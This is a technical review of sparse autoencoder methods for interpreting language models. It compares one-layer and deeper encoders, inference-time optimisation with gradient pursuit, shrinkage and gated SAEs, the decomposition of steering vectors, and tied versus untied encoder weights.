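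A better argument for one-layer encoders is their similarity to MLP layers. A neuron in an MLP layer takes the inner product of the activation vector with one weight vector, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity, and a latent in a one-layer encoder does the same. So if no one-layer encoder can isolate a feature, no single neuron in the next layer can either.

Neurons do not work alone, however. Take the three atoms at 120 degrees again, with non-negative coefficients and at most two atoms active, and let $p_j$ be the inner product of $x$ with $d_j$. No single ReLU neuron can compute the coefficient of $d_1$. That coefficient is positive for every direction between $d_2$ and $d_3$ on the side of $d_1$, a range of 240 degrees, while a neuron is positive only on one side of a straight line. Two neurons in successive layers are enough:

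$$z_1 = \tfrac23\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p_1 - p_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(p_2 - p_3)\big).$$

For $x = 0.4\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2$, the inner products are −0.1, 0.8 and −0.7. The inner neuron returns 1.5 and the outer neuron returns 0.6. Two thirds of 0.6 is 0.4, the true coefficient of $d_1$. The formula holds for every permitted code. A transformer has the connections needed to compute it, because its residual stream, the running sum that carries activations from layer to layer, would deliver both $x$ and the inner neuron's output to the outer neuron.

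This weakens the argument but does not refute it. A model could correct for interference where it matters to a prediction, but doing so for every feature would take a lot of capacity. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, far fewer than the number of pairs of features that might interfere. The one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied also has no later layer to hold the outer neuron. The argument therefore applies better to that model than to the deep models on which researchers have since used SAEs.

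O'Neill and colleagues respond to the concern by arguing that one-layer encoders are too restrictive, because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. But those rounds come before the activation vector, and the concern is about what comes after it. The complexity of the earlier computation does not determine whether a single neuron can easily read the resulting features or whether they are too crowded for any neuron to separate.

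### Represented, readable, used

"Access" in this debate covers three different claims about a feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two that concern geometry. Features are linearly represented if the activation vector is their weighted sum, $x = \sum_j z_j a_j$. A feature is linearly readable (they say "linearly accessible") if some probe vector $b_j$ recovers its value from one projection,

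$$|\langle b_j, x\rangle - z_j| < \varepsilon ,$$

for every input of interest. They note that researchers have often treated the two properties as equivalent, and quote as an example the 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, which argued that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature.

The two conditions require different numbers of dimensions. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once and decoding may be nonlinear, a classical result of compressed sensing shows that about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues prove that reading every feature with a linear probe requires at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions, and that on the order of $k^2\log m$ is enough. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples it for linear decoding.

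Interference between features explains the difference. When $k$ features are active, each of the others can add error to a probe's reading of one feature, and these errors may all have the same sign. To keep their sum below $\varepsilon$, each must stay below about $\varepsilon/k$, and fitting the same number of directions that close to perpendicular requires many more dimensions. Garg and colleagues also show that giving the probe a bias and a nonlinear activation function does not significantly raise the number of features, so their lower bound also applies to a ReLU latent.

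The worry about strong encoders thus depends on how tightly a model packs its features. If the packing is loose enough for linear probes to work, a one-layer encoder faces little interference and a solver can add little. If it is tighter, a solver can recover features that no single neuron can, but the model may not use them. The bounds do not show which case applies to a given model, partly because they cover every possible combination of $k$ features, whereas a model only has to handle the combinations that occur in text.

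*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) requires a sparse code and a well-behaved dictionary, so that compressed sensing can recover the code, but it does not require linear readability. It also partly addresses the concern that a strong method could find almost anything. If the true features occur in sufficiently rich combinations, any rival dictionary that offers an efficient trade-off between its size and the number of features per input must use at least twice as many features on some input. This result applies to exact descriptions of the activations, but real SAEs leave an error, so a rival dictionary may not need the extra features.

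Neither geometric property shows that the model uses the feature, since a probe may recover information that later layers don't use. A feature can also affect the output without any neuron isolating it. In the one-layer transformer, the path from the MLP neurons to the next-token scores is linear apart from any normalization, so each atom adds a fixed vector to those scores, scaled by its coefficient.

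Use is a causal claim, and testing it requires an intervention. Cunningham and colleagues ran one on a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They ran the model on two versions of a sentence, with different recipients, and moved the coefficients of selected latents from one run to the other:

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar c_j - c_j)\, d_j ,$$

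where $F$ is the selected set, $c_j$ the original coefficient and $\bar c_j$ the one from the other sentence. Near the middle of Pythia-410M, at layer 11, they needed to edit fewer latents than principal components to bring the output equally close to that of the other sentence. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The form of the edit also matters. It adds a difference to the original vector and keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, while an intervention that substitutes the SAE's reconstruction loses it. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for such interventions, warns that they become less faithful to the model as the reconstruction loss grows.

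Patching shows that the model responds to movement along an atom, but not whether a solver's coefficient describes the model better than a one-layer encoder's. Testing this requires inputs on which the two disagree. In the plane, $0.4\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2$ and $0.2\,d_2$ both have an inner product of −0.1 with $d_1$, so a neuron reading along $d_1$ responds identically to both, although only the first contains the feature. A general test would edit many activation vectors so that the solver's coefficient and the projection vary independently, then measure which better predicts the change in the model's output. To give the linear hypothesis its best chance, the experimenter should fit the projection to the output itself. If the output follows the solver's coefficient more closely than any single projection, the model computes something that a one-layer encoder misses. If one projection predicts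 the output just as well, the suspicion of Bricken and colleagues was right for that feature.

Another approach is to build a model whose features are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which each MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few value vectors, one for each active neuron. An SAE trained on those outputs recovered the value vectors less well than a transcoder, a network that learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder's vectors had 52.6% higher average cosine similarity to the true ones, and its error was 3.8 times lower. This supports the idea of imitating the model's own computation, though the transcoder also had the advantage of receiving the layer's input. Researchers could use the same model to score one-layer and deeper encoders against features it is known to use.

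### An MLP encoder on GPT-2 Small

O'Neill and colleagues tested a deeper encoder on a real language model. They trained three systems on residual-stream activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each system learned its own dictionary of 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. The first was an ordinary SAE with a ReLU encoder. The second used an MLP encoder with one hidden layer of 8,448 units and kept the linear decoder. The third had no trained encoder and computed its codes with the locally competitive algorithm, running 100 inference steps per batch. All three had the same L1 penalty.

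To score interpretability, they drew 500 latents at random from each system. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o the ten tokens that activated the latent most and the next-token predictions its decoder direction most raised and lowered, and GPT-4o wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the latent. They scored these predictions by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of activating examples found.

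| | One-layer SAE | MLP encoder | Locally competitive algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | about 18.6 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | none |
| Median F1 of explanations | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder reduced the error by a tenth while activating fewer latents. The difference in F1 is much larger. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the assumption that interpretability requires a simple encoder. The result is good evidence against the fear that powerful encoders produce unintelligible latents, but weaker evidence that depth made the latents easier to explain.

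The two trained encoders differ in much more than depth. The MLP encoder has about 149 million weights and the SAE's has 13 million, because the MLP's hidden layer connects 8,448 units to every latent. The MLP encoder also left twice as many latents dead, meaning they never activate. Raters can score only the latents that activate, and a system that keeps fewer of them may keep those that are easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues say that the MLP encoder's higher scores still need investigation.

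The explanations were based on each latent's strongest activations, which tend to be the easiest to interpret, so a latent that responds to legal terms when strongly active and to various unrelated things when weakly active could still score well. O'Neill and colleagues recommend sampling from the full range of activations in future.

Their significance test deserves less weight than a p-value under 0.001 normally would. They used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of scores across groups, and report a statistic of 1,856. With one score for each of 1,500 latents, it cannot exceed 1,499. Either they used several scores per latent, which would exaggerate the significance, or the reported figure is wrong.

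The results for the locally competitive algorithm are weak evidence about per-input inference. It activated far fewer latents than the other methods and had a higher error, so its results reflect a different trade-off between sparsity and error. None of its coefficients was exactly zero, so its L0 also depends on the cutoff for counting a latent as active, which was $10^{-5}$. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they had not optimized their implementation for this scale, and attribute the algorithm's low interpretability to suboptimal training.

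These numbers don't measure the amortization gap, because each system had its own dictionary. They also don't show whether GPT-2 uses the latents, because latents can get high explanation scores even when the model has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs on trained transformers with SAEs on transformers with random weights, and found the latents similarly interpretable under automated scoring. This can happen because text itself has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves some of it.

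### Extra layers in the decoder too

Abraham (2025), in *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, went further by adding nonlinear layers on both sides of the sparse code. The experiments used the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and 7.5 billion training tokens. With 12,288 latents and a TopK code, the deep version had lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE at the same number of active latents. Abraham calls this result unsurprising, and a network with more layers can hardly do worse if training goes well. The two versions also used different methods to combat dead latents.

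Interpretability was the more informative test. Abraham trained three autoencoders, each with 24,576 latents, 128 active at a time. One was an ordinary SAE, another had an extra layer of 1,536 units in both the encoder and the decoder, and the third had two extra layers in each, with 1,536 and 3,072 units. An automated pipeline wrote an explanation of each latent, then measured how accurately a language model could use the explanation to predict which snippets activate the latent (detection) and on which words (fuzzing). Both deeper autoencoders scored at least as well as the ordinary SAE on fuzzing and slightly better on detection.

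Dead latents were again a problem, and their share grew with depth. Because of this, Abraham declined to call the deep versions more interpretable. Abraham also did not control for the number of parameters. The post's results and those of the GPT-2 experiment by O'Neill and colleagues make it less likely that automated scores fall when an encoder gains a layer or two. But both experiments used the same small model and the same general kind of score, so any bias in the scoring would affect both.

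Abraham started with a design closer to O'Neill and colleagues', with extra layers only in the encoder, but dropped it early on. In the discussion under the post, he explains that its dead latents responded differently to design changes, and that finding interpretable latents would be more surprising if the decoder was nonlinear too. The nonlinear decoder makes his results hard to apply to the amortization gap, because a latent no longer adds a fixed direction, or atom, to the reconstruction, so there is no sparse coding problem whose solution the encoder's output could be compared with.

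A deeper encoder also makes the latents harder to connect to the rest of the model. A commenter pointed out that an ordinary SAE has one nonlinearity and Abraham's has three, which complicates tracing how latents in one layer produce latents in another. Abraham agreed but suggested that giving up such tracing might be acceptable if the latents became more meaningful. The post left open whether removing a latent would change the model's behaviour predictably.

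Another commenter stacked five TopK layers on the MLP activations of a tiny model trained on children's stories and reported an 84% improvement in the variance measure over one layer. An SAE with five times as many latents, and five times as many active at once, gave about the same gain. This suggests that the stack improved because it could use more latents, and that depth itself may have contributed little.

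Most SAEs still have one-layer encoders. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses the same encoder structure as work from 2023, with a matrix, a bias and a nonlinearity.

### Fitting noise, and doing the model's work for it

Better reconstruction can come from describing noise. Some atom always fits a little: among 16,896 randomly placed atoms in 768 dimensions, the best-aligned one has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with a vector of pure noise. A one-layer encoder picks up such chance alignments too. A solver can go on to adjust a whole set of coefficients until they jointly fit the noise as closely as the penalty allows, and an MLP encoder can learn to approximate this. Checking the error on held-out data catches an encoder that has memorized its training vectors, but it does not catch this kind of fitting, since every new vector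 brings new noise to fit. (Matching pursuit has an overfitting problem of its own.)

A better check is to feed the reconstruction back into the language model. If stronger inference captured only noise or features that the model does not use, the model's predictions would not improve. They improved in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where replacing a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit on a frozen, heavily compressed dictionary raised the recovered share of the model's performance by 0.073 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 for Llama-3.2-1B. At least part of what the encoder had missed therefore affected those models' predictions, though an overall score like this does not validate any particular latent.

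An encoder with several layers might also compute something that the model has not computed. Suppose the activation vector contains the two numbers of an addition problem as separate features, and a later layer of the model adds them. A deep encoder could add them itself and activate a latent for "the answer is 42". Someone reading that latent would think the model adds the numbers earlier than it does.

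A linear decoder makes it unlikely that a deeper encoder will learn latents for things the model has not yet computed, because a latent is useful only if adding its one fixed direction reduces the error. The vectors for 17 + 25 and 30 + 12 share no direction that stands for 42 until the model has worked out the sum. An encoder of any depth can still merge features that often occur together. With a suitable bias, a single ReLU latent can be made to fire only when two features are both present, and it then adds both their atoms at once. This lowers the L0 by one but represents as one feature what the model may treat as two. With a nonlinear decoder, latents no longer have to correspond to fixed directions. The code only has to identify the input well enough for the decoder to rebuild the vector, so in principle the latents could be arbitrary. Abraham's latents had understandable explanations,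 which suggests that training did not produce arbitrary ones.

Causal tests can fail to guard against an overpowered encoder. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine tests in which a researcher maps a network's hidden states to the variables of a simple algorithm, swaps a variable's value between two runs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that if the map can be any invertible nonlinear function, every network passes for every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In their experiments, nonlinear maps scored 100% on this test for the task of naming the recipient in a sentence, even though the language models had random weights and could not do the task.

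An MLP encoder with a linear decoder is far more constrained than those maps. The size of an edit can depend on the whole vector, but the edit must run along a fixed atom. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as a language model's training progressed. The encoder's complexity therefore affects how a causal result should be interpreted, and a result obtained through a deep encoder needs a control in which the same encoder, trained the same way, is applied to a model with random weights.

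## Optimizing the code at inference time with a trained dictionary, from 2024

Training a deeper encoder also trains a new dictionary, so the experiments on GPT-2 Small could not show how much an existing dictionary would benefit from better codes. A more direct test is to keep a trained SAE's decoder, discard its encoder, and solve for the code of each input. Lewis Smith ran this test in April 2024 for Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a collection of short research notes, and called the method inference-time optimisation (ITO).

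Smith mainly wanted to evaluate dictionaries separately from encoders. If the same solver computes codes for two dictionaries at the same L0, any difference in quality comes from the dictionaries. ITO also partly addresses the concern that a solver is too strong. Every atom was learned jointly with a one-layer encoder, so the solver adds no atoms and only computes how much of each one a vector contains.

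### Gradient pursuit

The solver was gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm from 2008 that falls between matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit. Smith's version for non-negative codes works as follows.

1. Start with every coefficient at zero, so that the residual $r$ is the whole input.
2. Compute the inner product of $r$ with every atom, and add the atom with the largest one to the active set.
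3. Form a list $g$ that holds these inner products for the active atoms and zero for all others. Among changes to the active coefficients, this direction reduces the squared error fastest.
4. Add $\eta g$ to the code, with the step size $\eta$ chosen as below.
5. Set any negative coefficient to zero, recompute the residual, and return to step 2 until the number of rounds equals the target L0.

The step size has an exact formula. With $c = Dg$, the squared error after the move is

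$$\|r - \eta c\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\eta\, c^{\top}r + \eta^2\|c\|^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $\eta = c^{\top}r / c^{\top}c$.

In each round gradient pursuit adjusts all the active coefficients, whereas matching pursuit changes only one and orthogonal matching pursuit refits them all exactly. The first two rounds of gradient pursuit match those of matching pursuit, because after round 1 the residual is perpendicular to the only active atom. Seeing a difference takes three atoms. Suppose each pair has an inner product of 0.5 and $x = 1.0\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2 + 0.6\,d_3$. After three rounds the codes are:

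| Method | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Tied one-layer encoder, no bias | (1.70, 1.60, 1.50) | 3.85 |
| Matching pursuit | (1.70, 0.75, 0.28) | 0.35 |
| Gradient pursuit | (0.98, 0.75, 0.53) | 0.01 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | (1.00, 0.80, 0.60) | 0 |

All four methods find the right atoms here. Matching pursuit set the coefficient on $d_1$ too high in round 1, when it also accounted for part of the signal from the other two atoms, and has not yet selected $d_1$ again to correct it. Gradient pursuit corrects most of the excess in round 3.

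Smith preferred gradient pursuit to the exact refit because solving a least-squares problem in every round runs poorly on the chips used for language models, while gradient pursuit needs only matrix multiplications. Each round still compares the residual with the whole dictionary, so a code with 40 active atoms takes at least 40 times the computation of a one-layer encoder.

### What the swap gained

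Smith tested the method on the MLP neurons of a one-layer language model, with dictionaries from SAEs trained under different L1 penalties. The measure was loss recovered,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)} ,$$

where CE is the language model's average prediction loss when it runs on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, on the original activations $x$, or on zeros. For a sense of scale, one SAE in the same update raised GPT-2 XL's loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeros raised it above 10, so the SAE recovered about 97.5%. The team considers the score less useful for deep models, where zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that the denominator becomes very large.

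At a given L0, gradient pursuit generally recovered more of the loss than the encoders. Smith called the improvement significant but plotted it without giving a number, and reported similar results for other sites and larger models. The solver did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so a strong solver cannot rebuild activations from just any large set of directions.

The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, even when the solver could use far fewer atoms. At about 20 active atoms, this dictionary did better than an SAE trained to be that sparse. Smith saw the same pattern after keeping the encoder and zeroing all but its $k$ largest outputs, so the advantage does not depend on gradient pursuit. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI independently found that training a ReLU SAE with a low sparsity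 penalty and making its codes sparser afterwards is sometimes better.

The practical advice would be to train at a higher L0 than one intends to use. But an SAE with an L0 of 99 may not need 99 atoms per input. ReLU encoders produce many tiny activations that count toward the L0 but contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction, so some of these dictionaries may have learned from sparser codes than their L0 suggests.

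### Shrinkage

Part of what a solver gains over a ReLU encoder has nothing to do with overlapping atoms. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty produces coefficients that are systematically too small, a fault known as shrinkage or feature suppression. It already appears with a single atom $d$ and an input $x = a\,d$, where $a > 0$. The loss is

$$\tfrac12 (a - z)^2 + \lambda z ,$$

and its derivative, $z - a + \lambda$, vanishes at $z = a - \lambda$. So the best coefficient is $\lambda$ too small, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda$, even though the atom could reconstruct the input perfectly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, leave out the factor of one half, which makes the loss $\lambda/2$. In their example, with $a$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, the SAE reconstructs 1 as 1/2.

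With several active atoms, the shortfall also depends on their overlap. If the support is right, the coefficients fall short by $\lambda G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where $G$ holds the inner products of the active atoms and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. For two atoms that overlap by −0.5, each coefficient is $2\lambda$ too small, which is why the codes in the first section's example were 0.1 too small at $\lambda = 0.05$. At an overlap of +0.5, each would be two thirds of $\lambda$ too small.

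An exact L1 solver shrinks coefficients in the same way as an L1-trained encoder, so shrinkage adds nothing to the amortization gap for the L1 loss. Gradient pursuit limits the number of atoms but does not penalize the size of their coefficients. Replacing an L1-trained encoder with gradient pursuit therefore changes the objective as well as the inference method, and can reduce reconstruction error even if the encoder solved the L1 problem exactly.

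Wright and Sharkey (2024) drew attention to the problem in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, two months before Google DeepMind's update. In one case they cite, replacing one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40. To undo the average shrinkage, they fine-tuned a scale factor for each latent after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues object that rescaling cannot repair encoder and decoder directions that the penalty distorted during training.

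They measure shrinkage with $\gamma$, the number that minimizes squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. A value below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, $\gamma$ was 0.77 for an ordinary SAE with an L0 of about 10, and 0.87 for one with an L0 of about 46.

Their own remedy, the gated SAE, separates two steps that a ReLU encoder combines. One part determines which latents are active, and the L1 penalty applies only to this part. The other estimates how strongly they are active. The two parts share their directions and differ only in scale and bias, so the encoder is equivalent to a one-layer JumpReLU encoder. Gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ of about 1, and in typical settings needed half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction.

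### Better magnitudes or a better choice of latents

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suspected that the solver was mostly relearning the encoder, then gaining accuracy through uninterpretable adjustments at low activation levels. The commenter proposed testing this by setting every activation below a threshold, such as 3, to zero for both methods. If the suspicion was right, the solver's accuracy advantage would disappear.

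The team replied that it had already run two other controls. In one, the encoder selected the latents with the $k$ largest activations, and an optimizer then set their coefficients. In the other, a learned rescaling corrected the encoder's shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently did better than both. The first control is more informative because it removes the encoder's errors of magnitude and its tiny activations. Gradient pursuit's remaining lead must come from which latents it selects, so the team is right that it chose better ones, in the sense that they reconstruct the activations better.

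The reply gives no figures for these controls and no results from the proposed threshold test. It predicts that thresholding would matter little, because gradient pursuit usually gives any latent it selects a sizeable coefficient. Small activations are more typical of the encoder.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the same limit to rescaling on the one-layer model. They froze an ordinary SAE's directions and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the gated SAE's advantage, so they concluded that gated training also learns better encoder and decoder directions. But when they replaced both encoders with gradient pursuit, the best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ordinary one. Most of the ordinary SAE's disadvantage in this model therefore seems to have come from its encoder, although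 the best ordinary dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99.

Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of magnitude errors in another way. They ran the encoder, fixed its choice of active latents, and optimized only the coefficients, keeping them non-negative. The coefficients rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as the account of shrinkage predicts, but did not tend to rise or fall in TopK SAEs, which train without an L1 penalty. The refinement still reduced reconstruction error and the language model's loss for both kinds, so a TopK encoder also gets individual magnitudes wrong, too high on some inputs and too low on others. A refined ReLU SAE was still worse than a TopK SAE, so the remaining gap must come from its choice of latents or its dictionary.

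*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the procedure and found a larger effect. Refinement closed 91% of the L1-trained SAE's reconstruction gap and raised its coefficients by nearly a quarter on average, while the TopK SAE's mean coefficient did not change. The share of an encoder's error that comes from magnitudes therefore varies widely between setups.

### A smaller gain on newer autoencoders

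Smith's experiment used ReLU SAEs, which can improve the most when a solver replaces the encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found a much smaller difference between encoder and solver for gated SAEs, and the learned rescaling showed that shrinkage alone could not account for this. Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the test on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. They used the dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 near 60, and let gradient pursuit use exactly as many atoms on each token as the encoder had used.

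The fraction of variance left unexplained by the reconstructions fell by 3 to 5%. This comparison comes close to the formal definition of the amortization gap because the dictionary and the number of atoms are fixed. It gives a lower bound on the gap, since a greedy solver may not find the best code.

Engels and colleagues were more interested in which part of the error the solver removed. They fit a linear map $B$ that predicts the SAE's error, $x - \hat{x}$, from the activation vector $x$. What this map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error:

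$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear}} .$$

If an SAE returned every vector 10% too short, for example, its error would be $0.1x$, which is linear in $x$. Ignoring a set of directions also produces linear error. Interference that changes which latents are active would mostly produce nonlinear error, so one might expect a better encoder to reduce the nonlinear part.

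Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suggest that it removes easy linear errors such as shrinkage, and note that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original vectors. But the shorter length is weak evidence of shrinkage because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input even when it is unbiased. An unbiased reconstruction that misses 19% of the squared length would be 10% shorter, since $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

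The nonlinear error did not appear to consist of features that the encoder had missed. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a dictionary with about 16,000 atoms. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. The amount of nonlinear error was also roughly constant across dictionary sizes at the same L0. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction recovered prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error does affect the language model's predictions.

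These results suggest that better inference on an existing Gemma Scope dictionary can improve reconstruction only slightly. A dictionary trained with a solver from the start might do better, since the Gemma Scope atoms adapted to a one-layer encoder. The results also don't show how accurate the codes are, which the synthetic data of O'Neill and colleagues and the solver swaps of 2026 address.

### Steering vectors and task vectors

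A trained encoder is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data, so a solver might seem to have a clear advantage on them. Researchers often want to decompose a steering vector, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Many steering vectors are differences between the activations on two contrasting prompts, or averages of such differences, whereas an SAE is trained only on the activations themselves.

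*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) gives two reasons why an encoder can encode steering vectors incorrectly. First, steering vectors have much smaller norms than ordinary activations, so the encoder's biases have a disproportionate effect. For a vector of zeros, the encoder's output depends only on the biases, and any active latents have nothing to do with the input. Second, the subtraction used to compute a steering vector removes components that nearly all activations share, and scaling the vector up does not restore them. For example, ordinary activations in the paper's model have a strongly negative component along the direction of latent 4888. An encoder can learn a bias that accounts for such a component, and may then incorrectly encode a vector that lacks it.

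Gradient pursuit uses no encoder biases and selects nothing for a vector of zeros. But Smith's version allows only non-negative coefficients, which suits activations better than differences between them. A feature present only in the subtracted prompt should have a negative coefficient in the steering vector. A non-negative solver has to leave the feature out or approximate its negative contribution with other atoms that point in the opposite direction.

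Another experiment in Google DeepMind's update shows that these negative terms can matter. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda studied a vector that makes GPT-2 XL write about weddings, made by subtracting the activations on a sentence about not talking about weddings from those on the positive version. They passed the two prompts through the SAE separately and subtracted the results, which keeps the encoder on familiar inputs. A steering vector built only from the positive prompt's top latents worked poorly, but it worked far better when they also subtracted the top three to five latents found only in the negative prompt. They could interpret the first three of these latents but could not explain why subtracting them helped so much. In an easier case, adding a single anger latent's direction steered the model better than the original anger vector did.

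*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning*, a 2025 study, used an SAE for Gemma 1 2B to decompose task vectors, which represent a task that a model has inferred from examples in its prompt. The SAE's encoder activated more than 10 latents on an average task vector. Most were irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction was noticeably less effective than the original vector. Inference-time optimization also failed to find a small set of latents that preserved the vector's effect. Low reconstruction error is a poor guide here because the largest components of a task vector need not be the ones that make the model perform the task.

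The researchers instead developed task vector cleaning, which optimizes the coefficients of the SAE's atoms separately for each task vector, under an L1 penalty. They measured how much the rebuilt vector improved the model's predictions on prompts without examples. Up to layer 14, the cleaned vectors worked about as well as the originals. The dictionary therefore contained usable directions for these tasks, even though neither the encoder nor gradient pursuit had found a small set that worked.

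### Are the solver's latents as interpretable?

There is little direct evidence on whether the solver's activations are as interpretable as the encoder's. Smith inspected a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference. The team later said that it had not run a systematic double-blind comparison, because of the time required, and Google DeepMind did not recommend ITO as a drop-in replacement for encoders without a more detailed study. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did collect blinded ratings, but they used them to compare gated SAEs with ordinary ones.

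Smith also plotted one interpretable latent's activations under both methods, at an L0 of about 40. The two agreed closely where the latent was strongly active but barely correlated where it was weakly active. Descriptions of latents usually rely on their strongest activations, so a description written for the encoder would probably fit the solver's strong activations too. It might fit the weak activations from one method, both or neither. The weak activations may differ because the encoder picks up interference from other atoms, or because the solver uses the atom to reduce a residual that has little to do with the atom's usual meaning.

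Greedy selection could also introduce a bias, because after a few rounds the residual is nearly perpendicular to the atoms already chosen, so an atom that closely resembles one of them is unlikely to be selected. If a word expresses two closely related features, the encoder can activate both, while gradient pursuit may assign almost all the activation to one. That makes the code sparser but may omit something the model represents. A blinded comparison could focus on such cases by asking raters to judge latents on tokens where only one method activates them.

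## Latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, 2023 to 2026

Gradient pursuit selects latents by comparing the residual only with their decoder directions, or atoms. A trained encoder has separate directions, so findings about a latent's encoder direction may not hold for its decoder direction. The difference between the two can correct for overlapping atoms, but it can also cause a researcher who looks only at which latents are active to miss a feature.

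### Tied and untied weights

An SAE has tied weights if each latent's encoder and decoder directions are equal ($W = D^{\top}$), and untied weights if training can set the two separately. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights, while Bricken and colleagues left them untied because the encoder directions in their trained SAEs had moved away from the decoder directions in a way that looked useful.

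Bricken and colleagues argue that untied weights give the encoder more capacity. Their example is three latents for different kinds of text in base64, a format that encodes binary data as letters and digits. The decoder directions were close together. The encoder directions were also similar but further apart, which reduced crosstalk, the activation of one latent by another's feature. The argument rests on intuition and anecdotal evidence, without a controlled comparison.

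Neel Nanda trained an SAE on another one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with their paper, that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. His explanation was that the encoder direction is the projection that best detects a feature despite interference from similar ones, while the decoder approximates the feature's own direction. He also found that more than half of the latents rarely fired, and that nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction but different decoder directions. On one input, 95% of them fired together, although their decoder directions alone would have suggested many separate features.

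Later measurements of the cosine between encoder and decoder directions vary. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57 for an SAE trained on text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts). Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a mean of about 0.8 in most layers of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and about 0.55 in early layers. The SAEs they examined for Llama 3.1 8B had substantially lower values at every depth. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, and 0.5 is 60 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of this size have a cosine near zero, so the two directions of a typical latent are clearly related but far from interchangeable.

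Some researchers tie the encoder and decoder weights at initialization, then let them diverge during training. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does this so that each latent starts with matching "detector" and "writer" directions.

### The best direction for reading a coefficient

Two overlapping atoms in a plane show why the directions should sometimes differ. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which have an inner product of 0.6, and let $x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$. A tied encoder reads the first coefficient as

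$$d_1^{\top}x = z_1 + 0.6\,z_2 .$$

If $x$ is just $d_2$, this gives 0.6 for an atom that is absent. A bias of −0.6 would remove the false reading, but it would also subtract 0.6 from every true coefficient and miss those below 0.6. The direction $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$ avoids the problem because its inner product is 1 with $d_1$ and $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ with $d_2$, so $w_1^{\top}x$ is exactly $z_1$. Since $w_1$ has length 1.25, its cosine with $d_1$ is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The decoder direction still has to be $(1, 0)$, because the feature adds that direction to $x$.

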